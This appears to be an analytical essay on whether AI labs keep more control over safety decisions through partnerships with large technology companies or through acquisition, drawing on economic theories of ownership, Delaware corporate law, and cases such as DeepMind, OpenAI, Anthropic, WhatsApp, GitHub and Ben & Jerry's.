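# Whether partnerships protect an AI lab's safety independence better than acquisition

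## What safety independence means and how the two kinds of deal differ

A frontier lab trains AI models that are among the most capable in the world. The training costs more than a young company can earn, so the best-known labs have turned to a few large technology companies for money and computing power. DeepMind sold itself to Google. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed separate companies and signed contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Either way, the lab depends on a company that earns more when models ship early and sell widely. That interest can conflict with a judgement that a model is too dangerous to release, or that a particular customer should not have it.

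Safety independence is a lab's ability to make safety decisions that go against the commercial interest of the company behind it, and to keep those decisions from being overruled. People disagree about whether a lab keeps more of this independence with a partner than with an owner, and the question is hard to settle because the evidence comes from so few companies.

### Acquisition, partnership, and licence-and-hire

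An acquisition gives the buyer ownership of the lab and the legal right to direct it. The buyer becomes the lab's parent company and can replace the chief executive, move teams, set budgets and sign contracts on the lab's behalf. If the parent chooses not to use these powers, economists would say that it holds formal authority (the legal right to decide) while the lab holds real authority (effective control over decisions) for as long as the parent holds back.

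In a partnership, a large company supplies money, computing power or distribution, and the lab remains a separate company. The partner has a contract and often a minority stake, but no general right to give orders. Much of what the public knows about these contracts comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, which compelled Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information. The staff found that partners held significant equity and some rights to a share of revenue. The labs had to spend a large part of the money they received on the partner's own cloud services, which the staff called circular spending. Some agreements also gave the partner exclusive or preferential treatment, consultation rights, or possible influence through board seats, and the deals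 left open a later purchase of the whole lab. The information runs to September 2024, and the companies have since rewritten several terms.

Partnerships vary widely. A partner with exclusive rights and a voice on the board is much closer to an owner than one with a supply contract and some non-voting stock.

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a lab's technology and hires most of its staff without buying the lab. The lab still legally exists, with its charter and board, but its researchers now work for an employer that the charter does not bind. The effect on safety independence is close to that of an acquisition, but protections that the founders wrote to stop a sale may never apply because the lab has not been sold.

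### Three labs

Google confirmed in January 2014 that it had bought DeepMind, for a reported $400 million to $500 million (*Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, 2014). According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on the writer Sebastian Mallaby's account, the founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman later persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the lab go, but Google kept it. In August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, named no successor. DeepMind's chief technology officer now runs the lab as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers interviewed for Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout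 led to the unraveling* (2026) saw the change as a loss of independence, but a Google spokesperson told Nolan that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

OpenAI has had Microsoft as a partner since 2019. When the two renegotiated in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) put its stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. The companies loosened the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, OpenAI may serve customers through any cloud provider, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030 up to a total cap (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft has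 come to depend on OpenAI too. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

Google and Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put Amazon's holding at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in non-voting stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its public offering, a body of financially disinterested trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and a company belonging to the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The commercial ties are larger than the shareholdings suggest. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion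 with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the partners' cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google promised up to $40 billion in April 2026, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), $10 billion of conditional financing remained after Google bought about $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering.

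### Four powers and three tests

A lab can be independent in one respect and not in another, so it helps to divide safety independence into four powers.

- An oversight body that can overrule management. A board or a trust qualifies if it can dismiss executives or block a decision. A panel that can only give advice does not.
- A safety team with secure staff and computing power. Researchers who look for dangerous capabilities need the same scarce chips as the product teams, and they need to keep their jobs after delivering bad news. Where the team sits matters too. In August 2026 DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described Google's plan to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the part of the company closest to lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would find it harder to identify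 risks in new models.
- The decision to release or withhold a model. Labs usually write down how they will decide in a safety framework, a published policy tying dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The power itself belongs to whoever can order a launch over an objection.
- The power to refuse certain uses. A lab exercises it through use restrictions, contract terms that forbid customers to use a model for, say, autonomous weapons.

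Three tests apply to each power. The removal test is who can take the power away without the lab's consent. The answer should be in charters, share terms and contracts, though the crucial document is often private. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined Anthropic's certificate of incorporation as it stood shortly before the public offering and found no clause that would let other shareholders override the Trust. The writer concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

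The use test is whether anyone has exercised the power against commercial interest. Without such a case, an outsider cannot tell a strong power from one that has survived because it never cost anybody money. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines by August 2026, but the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed a failure to prioritise coding ability. Google wanted to ship the model and could not, so the delays are not evidence of a power to withhold it.

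The durability test asks whether the decision held once the people it hurt had time to respond. A lab fails it if management reverses the decision within days, and also if the policy changes quietly a year later. In practice the tests call for evidence like this:

| Power | Removal: who could take it away? | Use: what would count as a costly exercise? | Durability: what would show that it held? |
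|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | Whoever can dissolve it, replace its members or amend its charter | It blocks a profitable deal or dismisses an executive | The decision stands and the members keep their seats |
| Safety team | Whoever sets its budget, chips and reporting line | It gets computing power that a product team wanted | It keeps that share through the next reorganisation or product rush |
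| Release decision | Whoever can order a launch, or holds a licence to launch the model itself | The lab holds back a finished model that would sell | The model stays back until the safeguards exist, even if a rival launches first |
| Refusing uses | Whoever can sign contracts for the lab, or resell the model on other terms | The lab turns down a paying customer | The restriction survives the customer's retaliation |

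The licences in the table matter mainly for partnered labs. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models lets it serve its own customers, so a refusal by OpenAI does not necessarily bind Microsoft. How far it does depends on contract terms that the two companies have published only in summary.

### The two positions

One view is that a lab keeps real authority over safety in a partnership. A partner cannot dismiss the lab's board, transfer its safety team or sign a contract in its name, while Google could reorganise DeepMind in a week and refuse for three years to let it go. A partner also has reason to be careful with a lab that has become valuable to it. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic stock produced most of the $62.9 billion that Amazon gained on its private holdings between January and September 2026, so Amazon would damage its own asset by withholding chips from the lab. Some people who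 leave an owned lab give a similar reason. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until August 2026, left to found a public benefit corporation with Google as investor and cloud provider. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes an interview in which he said the new company might take decisions that do not serve its purely financial interests. He had scientific research in mind, so the remark is only indirect support on safety.

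The opposing view is that partnership leaves safety authority nominal and fragile, because a company that rents a lab its chips, resells its models and holds back money until the lab meets targets can influence it without a vote. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud providers may put their own computing needs first, along with those of rivals they have invested in, and that conflicts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lichtenberg noted that Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's study as the agency's chair, still sees deep conflicts in these stakes. Sceptics also doubt the legal safeguards. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post written well before the public offering, cited Anthropic's statement that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and suggested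 that Amazon and Google might control enough shares to matter. Their stock now has no vote, which weakens that worry, but the secrecy of the supermajority thresholds remains a fair complaint.

### Partner pressure and the lab's own commercial pressure

Either position can lead people to misread failures. When a partnered lab drops a safeguard, critics attribute this to the partner's influence, but a lab has many reasons of its own to do so. It competes with other labs for customers and researchers, its staff own shares, and its investors expect growth.

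Partner pressure means that a partner uses something it controls (money, chips, distribution, a licence, a board seat) to change a lab's safety decision. The lab's own commercial pressure is everything that would push the decision the same way if the partner had never expressed a view. The two can look alike, as Anthropic's cloud bill shows. Its minimum commitments to Google and Amazon average roughly $27 billion a year, which gives it a strong motive to release and sell models. This is commercial pressure, even though the money goes to two partners, because Anthropic would face a similar bill from any supplier of that much computing power. It would become partner pressure only if Google or Amazon offered easier terms, or threatened harsher ones, to get a safety concession.

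Going public changes the comparison between partnership and acquisition. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* argues that a share sale reduces Anthropic's reliance on Google and Amazon. It also gives Anthropic a share price, which creates new commercial pressure that no partner controls.

The 2026 dispute over military use shows why the distinction matters. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for "any lawful purpose", a term that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the fight could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Google and OpenAI both accepted the standard for classified work. One partnered lab, Anthropic, therefore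 passed the use test, while another, OpenAI, had the same result as Google's owned lab. Nolan's account does not suggest that Microsoft pushed OpenAI into signing, and OpenAI had an obvious interest of its own in a large government customer.

Anthropic's refusal is only limited evidence that it is free from its partners. Amazon and Google both signed the kind of deal Anthropic rejected, so the refusal shows that a lab can depart from its partners' commercial choices. But Google sells Gemini, a rival to Anthropic's Claude, and Amazon sells its own Nova models. A partner that also competes with the lab loses little when the lab turns business away. A stronger test would be a refusal that cost Amazon or Google a lot of revenue, such as holding back for months a model that their cloud customers were waiting to buy.

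Who made the decision also determines who can reverse it. If OpenAI's managers loosen a restriction to win revenue, OpenAI's board can tighten it again without asking Microsoft. If Google loosens one, DeepMind's managers can object, but they need Google's agreement to restore it.

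## Why an owner's promise of independence is hard to bind

A parent company can sincerely promise independence to a lab it is buying, but the promise is harder to keep years later, when doing so costs the parent money. Economists have studied such promises since the 1980s, mostly in industries other than AI, and several concluded that an owner has trouble binding itself even when it wants to.

### Who decides what the contract leaves open

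No contract between a lab and a large company can list every dispute they will have. Nobody drafting one in 2019 could have described the models of 2026, let alone the tests each should pass before release.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory of the firm on such gaps. They divided contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract spells out, and residual rights, which cover everything else, and they defined ownership as holding the residual rights. In their simplest example, a publisher hires a printer for a fixed number of copies. If the book sells well and the publisher wants a second print run that the contract does not mention, the owner of the press decides whether to print.

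If a partnered lab's new model is unexpectedly good at hacking and the contract has no clause on how long to test it, the lab decides, whereas if the lab had been acquired, its parent company would decide.

Grossman and Hart argued that an owner cannot commit itself to intervening only where that clearly does good. This would apply to a buyer that promised to leave a lab alone. Residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could specify in advance, so a promise to use them sparingly gives a court nothing precise to enforce. This can reduce investment before any dispute arises. In their model, two managers invest in a joint project before the unforeseen decisions come up, and the manager who has lost control invests less because they expect a smaller share of the gains. At a lab, researchers would have less reason to spend years building tests for dangerous capabilities if somebody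 else could set the results aside.

The theory supports partnership less than this suggests. Grossman and Hart noted that a good reputation can support promises inside one firm as well as between two, so keeping the firms separate doesn't by itself make promises more trustworthy. They also pointed out that outside investors may refuse to fund a project unless its manager gives up some control, since a manager who keeps all of it could divert the returns. A lab that needs tens of billions of dollars is in this position, and it may sign away its residual rights one contract clause at a time.

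They tested the theory on the insurance business, where some agents own their list of clients and can take those clients to another insurer. These agents brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, where renewals depend on the agent's continued effort, but only about 12% in life insurance, where customers tend to stay anyway. Ownership of the list mattered more than whether the agent was called an employee. A lab's closest equivalent to a client list is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A lab can take its weights to another cloud company, but if it has licensed them to its partner, the partner keeps a copy.

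### Authority on loan

Owners nonetheless leave many decisions to the people below them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, attributed this to differences in information. In their model, a principal (here, the parent) and an agent (the lab) each put effort into finding out which of several projects is good. The parent learns the answer with probability E and the lab with probability e. An informed parent chooses the project it prefers. An uninformed parent accepts the lab's recommendation, because choosing without information could be worse. The lab therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e.

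The parent chooses how much effort to spend, and its best choice satisfies

(1 − αe) × B = g′(E)

where B is the parent's profit from its preferred project, α measures how far the lab's favourite project also serves the parent, and g′(E) is the cost to the parent of a little more attention. The parent looks harder when more money is at stake and when the lab's goals differ from its own. Suppose that the lab knows its field well, so that e is 0.9. If the parent hardly looks (E = 0.1), the lab decides 81% of the time. If AI becomes central to the parent's business and E rises to 0.7, the share drops to 27%, and in the full model it drops further, because a lab that expects its parent to overrule it puts less effort into finding out. Nothing in the lab's legal position has changed.

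Aghion and Tirole listed other conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including an overloaded boss and decisions too urgent for a proper review. Reputation can also help, because a boss who deals with many subordinates over many years may gain by becoming known for stepping in only on important matters. But this offers little protection for safety decisions, since holding back a flagship model is about as important a matter as a parent has. Ten years without interference in research topics would be little evidence that the parent would accept a six-month delay to its main product.

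In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose goals differ enough from its boss's does better by withholding information, since a well-informed boss is more likely to overrule it. An independent agent always gains from sharing. An owned lab might then have a reason to keep early signs of danger from its parent that a partnered lab would lack. Aghion and Tirole doubted that the result for independent agents would hold in richer models, where such an agent might withhold information to extract a payment.

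*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) assumes that nobody can transfer a decision right inside a firm by contract, because the boss can always reverse the decision. Delegated authority therefore lasts only while the boss gains more from keeping its word than from breaking it once. Suppose a parent company could gain 100 once by breaking its promise to a lab, and it discounts the future at 10% a year. If the lab's trust is worth 12 a year to the parent, it is worth 120 in total and the parent keeps the promise. If the trust is worth only 8 a year, the total is 80 and the parent breaks it. On this account, a boss who wants to give authority away permanently has to sell the unit. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for something close to that kind of separation.

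### Whom a subsidiary's directors serve

Delaware law, under which many large American companies are incorporated, gives a lab's board little legal basis for resisting a parent that wavers on its promise of independence. Justice Walsh's 1988 opinion for the state's Supreme Court in *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp* concerned Panhandle, a pipeline company about to spin off its oil and gas subsidiary, Anadarko. Panhandle's shareholders were to receive Anadarko's stock on October 1, 1986, and investors had been trading it in advance for three weeks. On September 30 Anadarko's board approved new contracts with Panhandle by three votes to two. All three directors in favour held posts at Panhandle or its other subsidiaries. The one director with no such tie voted against, and Anadarko's general counsel had warned that unfair contracts would breach the board's duty to the incoming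 shareholders.

By Anadarko's account, the contracts settled Panhandle's past debts to Anadarko for less than ten cents on the dollar and made Anadarko cover a possible liability of several billion dollars to Algeria's state oil company. A new board rescinded them, and the dispute went to court. Walsh acknowledged the "obvious one-sidedness" of the agreements, but Anadarko lost. Panhandle was its sole owner until the shares changed hands, and the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders.

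The court ruled only on the prospective shareholders' claims, but it treated the duty to the parent as settled law and cited earlier cases. Directors of an owned lab who blocked a profitable launch could argue that the delay served the parent, for instance by avoiding a scandal or a lawsuit, but not that the public's safety came before the parent's interest. The parent could also replace them if it disagreed. DeepMind began as a British company, so Delaware's rule is only a guide to its position, though a sole shareholder can also remove directors under English law.

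Directors of a partnered lab answer to more people. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must weigh the interests of people affected by the company's conduct as well as those of stockholders. A partner with a minority stake is only one of those stockholders. Courts seldom second-guess how directors balance these interests, so the rule allows a board to put safety first but doesn't require it to.

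### An example with numbers

Suppose a lab has finished a model and wants six more months to test it. An early release is worth 100 to the large company behind the lab, and the delay is worth 80 to the lab. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

A parent can order the release, but if it breaks its promise, researchers may resign and the founders of the next company it wants to buy will trust it less. The parent overrules the lab if its loss from breaking the promise is below 100, and waits if the loss is above 100. The value the lab places on the delay, even if it is 500, affects this decision only if it makes more people resign.

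A partner cannot give the order, so it must pay the lab or threaten it.

Suppose a lab values a delay for testing at 80 and its partner values early release at 100. They can settle on a payment of 90, and the model ships early. In Grossman and Hart's theory, two sides that can bargain freely once the decision arrives choose whatever is worth most to them jointly, whoever owns what, and ownership only affects who ends up with the money. Partnership alone therefore lets the lab charge for giving up its delay, which is weaker protection than a veto. The delay survives if the lab values it at more than 100 or refuses to sell at any price. A partnered lab that values the delay at 120 keeps testing, while an owned lab with the same valuation does so only if breaking the promise would cost the parent more than 100. The owned lab cannot pay its parent to keep the promise, because its money already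 belongs to the parent.

Neither figure includes harm to anyone else. If the untested model might do damage of 1,000 to the public, the lab and its partner could still make their deal at 90. A rule that forbids a lab's directors to trade safety for money would help prevent such a deal if someone enforces it. Even then, a partner could instead offer something that serves the mission, such as more computing power for safety research.

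The partner can also threaten to withdraw its chips and distribution and take its business to a rival lab that will release early. Suppose early release is worth 100 to the partner and delay is worth 80 to the lab, while withdrawal would cost the partner 150 and the lab 200. The partner would lose 50 overall by leaving, so a lab that knows these figures can ignore the threat. If good substitutes for the lab's models then appear and cut the partner's cost to 50, the partner would gain 50 overall by leaving, and the threat becomes credible. The lab gives up a delay worth 80 to avoid losing 200, and it receives nothing in return.

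This reasoning depends on the partner having a rival lab to turn to. Otherwise, its only reason to leave after a refusal would be to look tough in later disputes.

| Route to an early release | The delay holds if | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Parent gives an order | Breaking the promise costs the parent more than it gains | The cost must exceed 100 |
| Partner offers payment | The lab values the delay above the partner's gain, or refuses to sell | The delay must be worth more than 100, or have no price |
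| Partner threatens to withdraw | Withdrawal costs the partner more than it gains, or costs the lab less than the delay is worth | The partner's cost must exceed 100, or the lab's must be under 80 |

A partnered lab has to withstand the conditions in both of the last two rows. It also has to want the delay, an assumption behind the numbers so far. Partnership can protect the delay less well than ownership. A parent that would lose 130 by breaking its word accepts the delay, while a partner that would lose 50 by withdrawing can make the lab give it up.

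Uncertainty also weakens the lab, which may not know whether the partner's cost is 150 or 50. If the lab thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the partner would carry out its threat, the expected loss (40% of 200) exceeds the 80 that the delay is worth, so even an empty threat works. For a lab so dependent that it would lose 800 if the partner withdrew, the threshold falls to 10%. The remedy is to have other suppliers, so that the lab loses less if the partner withdraws. *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga* (Groza, 2025) describes OpenAI's ties to Microsoft loosening from June 2024 and its $12 billion deal with another cloud company, CoreWeave. An owned lab has no comparable option, apart from its staff walking out.

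Higher stakes weaken the independence of both acquired and partnered labs. If the early release is worth 300 rather than 100, a parent that would lose 130 by breaking its promise now breaks it, and a partner that would lose 150 by withdrawing can now credibly threaten to withdraw. If a parent kept its promise or a partner held back in several small disputes, that is weak evidence of what either would do in a large one.

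### Can an owner tie its own hands?

A parent company might bind itself by giving up the power to break its promise, but theorists disagree on whether it can. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy assumed it could not. Aghion and Tirole allowed that a contract, a charter or the law can give a subordinate an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. They also thought that law or contract should protect employees from orders to cover up a scandal or pollute a river. Much depends on who holds the right and who can go to court over it.

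Writing the promise into the subsidiary's charter achieves little, because the parent is the only shareholder and can vote to amend it. A contract between parent and lab is similarly weak, because the lab's directors decide whether to sue, and under the Delaware rule those directors serve the parent. The founders could sign the contract in their own names when they sell, which would give someone outside the parent a claim, but they would still have to persuade a court that a particular release broke a promise about "safety". Contracts suit use restrictions better than release decisions, because a ban on autonomous weapons is much easier to write down than a right to hold back any model that seems too dangerous.

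A trust, or a foundation that controls the board, puts the right further from the owner. The *Amoral Drift* chapter reports that foundation-controlled firms are more common in Europe than in the United States, and that research has found them reasonably profitable. Keeping the foundation's directors somewhat separate from the firm's managers seems to help protect the mission. But a trust set up for a purpose, with no named beneficiaries, needs an appointed enforcer to watch the trustees. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its stockholders can sue over its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The chapter objects that stockholders would presumably not sue trustees who let an unsafe but profitable strategy through. If a parent company created the trust, the parent would be the lab's only stockholder.

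Trustees also need to understand what the lab is doing. By the logic of Aghion and Tirole, a trustee with a legal veto but no technical staff would mostly approve what management proposes, so management would hold real authority even though the trustee held formal authority.

Public officials make stronger enforcers because the parent can neither dismiss them nor amend their powers. OpenAI is the nearest example, though it is a partnered lab. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose moving control of OpenAI's most advanced work from its nonprofit to a for-profit company. Oliver Hart, of the 1986 theory, signed the letter, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. The attorneys general allowed a restructuring in return for commitments. Not For Private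 Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions and says the most important is a duty on directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security matters.

In the example's terms, that duty is meant to make the delay impossible to buy. The officials had the leverage to demand it because OpenAI's controlling body was a charity. An attorney general would not have the same leverage over an ordinary start-up that sells itself to a technology company, although a competition authority reviewing the sale might attach conditions. Enforcement also depends on an official noticing a breach and being willing to spend years fighting over it.

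An owner can bind itself, but doing so means giving up part of its ownership. A parent that gives an outside body an enforceable veto over releases no longer holds the residual right to release, so on that decision its lab is in roughly the same position as a partnered lab. Buyers pay billions for control and have little reason to give up that part of it. The record of earlier technology acquisitions bears on how far buyers have kept promises of independence in practice.

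### The patient owner

The other reply is that a parent can overrule its lab but probably won't want to, because a company with steady profits from advertising or software does not need next quarter's revenue from AI. A separate lab needs that revenue to satisfy its investors and pay for chips.

In the same example, suppose the extra testing is still worth 80 to a partnered lab for safety reasons, but six months of lost sales would cost it 90. The lab releases early without any partner paying or threatening it. A rich parent might value the same early release at only 30 and lose 60 by breaking its promise, so it waits, and its lab does the extra testing that the partnered lab skips.

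*Amoral Drift* further supports the reply. The chapter takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used the term for public companies' tendency to shed their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a responsible company and run it less responsibly at a higher profit. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Boards anticipate this and drop the commitments first. OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their shareholders to prevent something similar, but the chapter argues that they remained exposed to pressure from suppliers and employees who also hold a stake in future profits. In a partnered lab, the people who could most disrupt the work are often those who gain most from growth.

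The reply's weakness is that a parent's patience depends on how little the lab matters to it. If a rival's AI product starts to threaten the parent's main source of steady profits, the value of an early release may jump from 30 to 300, while the parent's loss from breaking its promise stays at 60. Aghion and Tirole's equation also implies that a parent with more at stake examines the lab's recommendations more closely and accepts fewer of them. If the parent is a public company, it is also exposed to the drift that Hart and Zingales described, unless its founders have kept enough votes to block a takeover.

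A partnered lab can in principle limit the pressure on itself by borrowing less and growing more slowly. But a lab gives up most of that freedom when it promises its cloud suppliers tens of billions of dollars a year, as Anthropic has. A patient owner is therefore a serious alternative for a lab that its parent treats as long-term research, but a much weaker one for a lab whose models go straight into the parent's main products, as Gemini does at Google.

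## What happened to independence promises at companies Big Tech bought

Buyers often say that a company they are acquiring will keep running itself. Facebook, now called Meta, said this about the photo app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging app WhatsApp in 2014. Microsoft said it in 2018 about GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. No outside body was responsible for enforcing these assurances. Two other deals did seem to make someone responsible. The European Commission, which polices mergers in the EU, set conditions when Google bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the contract gave an independent board authority over the brand's social mission.

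### WhatsApp

Facebook (2014) announced in February 2014 that it was buying WhatsApp, and said that WhatsApp would continue to operate independently and that its co-founder and chief executive, Jan Koum, would join Facebook's board. Facebook paid about $16 billion, plus $3 billion in stock, vesting over four years, for WhatsApp's founders and employees. WhatsApp's own announcement, which NDTV reprinted, told users that nothing would change for them and that they would see no ads. Hempel (2014), in *Facebook to acquire mobile messaging service WhatsApp*, reported that an investor said Facebook had assured the founders the app could stay free of advertising, and she expected Koum's board seat to help him insist on it. A month later, Koum denied on the company's blog that WhatsApp would start collecting new kinds of data, and wrote, "Our principles will not change" (WhatsApp, 2014).

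The data promise lasted two and a half years, until WhatsApp changed its privacy policy in August 2016 so that Facebook could link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities (Telecompaper, *EC fines Facebook EUR 110 mln for misleading WhatsApp info*, 2017). During the 2014 merger review, Facebook had told the European Commission that it could not reliably match the two sets of accounts automatically. The Commission found that the matching was already technically possible at the time (Reuters, *EU fines Facebook 110 million euros over WhatsApp deal*, 2017), and in May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, then about $122 million.

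The fine was about 0.6% of the $19 billion price. Agence Europe noted that the Commission could have fined Facebook about twice as much, up to a ceiling of 1% of annual turnover, but gave it credit for cooperating and left the merger approval standing. The decision penalized Facebook for misleading a regulator. It gave nothing to WhatsApp's users, who had received the promise, and did not make the account linking unlawful.

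Koum's co-founder Brian Acton left in 2017, and Koum left in 2018, giving up the board seat too. Acton later said the founders had one written protection, a clause that would vest all their remaining stock at once if Facebook began making money from the app without their consent. Facebook's lawyers argued that the company was only exploring such plans, and Acton gave up about $850 million rather than fight. The clause would at most have compensated the founders, since it gave them no power to stop Facebook.

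The advertising promise lasted much longer. Meta began placing ads inside WhatsApp in June 2025, eleven years after the deal and seven after the last founder left. WhatsApp had dropped its dollar-a-year fee in 2016, so it earned little for most of that time, and Meta could afford to wait because its other apps sold so much advertising. This somewhat supports the argument that a rich owner can be patient, but it also shows that an owner can abandon a promise after the people who obtained it have left.

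### Instagram and GitHub

Facebook's promise to Instagram was vaguer, and the later dispute was over resources. Co-founder Kevin Systrom stayed six years. SiliconANGLE's *Instagram co-founder supports FTC's case in landmark Meta monopoly trial* (2025) traced his 2018 resignation to growing tension with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. In April 2025, Systrom testified in the FTC's antitrust case against Meta that Zuckerberg "was not investing in Instagram because he believed we were a threat" (Fortune, 2025). Instagram had a billion users, about 40% of Facebook's number, but only about 1,000 employees to Facebook's 35,000, according to Storyboard18's *Instagram co-founder testifies Zuckerberg feared app's success, leading to resource starvation* (2025).

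After the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of Facebook users' data, Zuckerberg publicly committed billions of dollars to trust and safety, the work of protecting users from abuse. Systrom testified that Instagram received "zero" of it and had to rely on a central team more focused on Facebook (techyes' *Instagram co founder zuckerberg saw us as a threat to facebook*). If he was right, Facebook weakened Instagram's safety work without overruling any of its decisions, by keeping the staff on a central team.

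Systrom may have been wrong about Instagram's budget. Zuckerberg had testified the week before that Meta invested heavily in Instagram, and Systrom, who left after a quarrel, was not a neutral witness. Head counts can also understate a parent's investment when the subsidiary uses its servers, sales force and engineers. The judge ruled for Meta in November 2025 because the FTC had not shown that the company still held a monopoly, so he did not have to decide which man was right about the budget.

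GitHub lost its independence more quietly. When Microsoft agreed to buy it for $7.5 billion, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that GitHub would operate independently and stay open to all developers. GitHub kept its own chief executive for seven years, although according to techyes the reporting line first changed in 2021, when the chief executive began reporting to the head of Microsoft's developer division. In August 2025 the chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, announced his departure. Microsoft decided not to replace him and gave his main responsibilities to CoreAI, its new engineering group for AI tools (SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to integrate GitHub more closely with its CoreAI unit* (2025)). TechRadar's *GitHub CEO resigns* quoted Nadella as saying that "internal organizational boundaries are meaningless".

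Nobody could point to a term that Microsoft had broken, because "independently" had never been defined. The timing fits Aghion and Tirole's account of real authority, in which a parent company watches a unit more closely as the unit becomes more valuable to it. By 2025, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had made GitHub central to Microsoft's AI business. Google made a similar move a year later, when it did not name a new chief executive for DeepMind.

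### Fitbit

The Commission cleared Google's purchase of Fitbit in December 2020 on the condition that Google keep commitments about its conduct, whereas with WhatsApp it had relied partly on what Facebook told it about the technology. Google may not use health and fitness data from wearable devices in the European Economic Area for advertising, and must store that data separately from the data it uses for advertising. The commitments last ten years, and the Commission can extend the one on advertising by up to another ten. An independent trustee monitors compliance.

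The Commission can fine a company that breaks a merger commitment up to 10% of its turnover, ten times the maximum Facebook faced for its misleading answers, and can withdraw its approval of the deal.

The Fitbit commitments are narrow, though. They protect Europeans' data and competition between device makers, but not Fitbit's management, brand or product decisions, and Google has been free to absorb the company. A competition regulator can ask only for terms that competition law allows, and a lab's right to delay a dangerous model would be hard to justify on those grounds. The advertising commitment also restricts a use that Google can do without, since it has plenty of other data for targeting ads. A harder test will come when the commitment's ten-year term ends.

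### Ben & Jerry's

Unilever's promise to Ben & Jerry's was far more detailed than anything the technology founders are known to have obtained. Unilever paid $326 million, and according to Fortune (2026), people held up the deal as a model for years. The merger agreement, published as *Exhibit (2)(b)*, set up a board of eleven. Unilever's American subsidiary, Conopco, chose one director. Seven independent directors chose their own successors, an outside firm named two more directors, and the chief executive had the last seat. As sole shareholder, Conopco had to elect the independents' candidates, and could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independents asked in writing.

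The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the integrity of the brand. It could block new products, changes to product standards, marketing material or uses of the trademark if a majority reasonably judged them inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever controlled finance and operations, had final say over the annual business plan, and appointed the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Unilever had sold back some of its residual rights. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief the foundation filed together with the company and the independent directors, quotes Unilever's former chief counsel on how permanent this arrangement was meant to be: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

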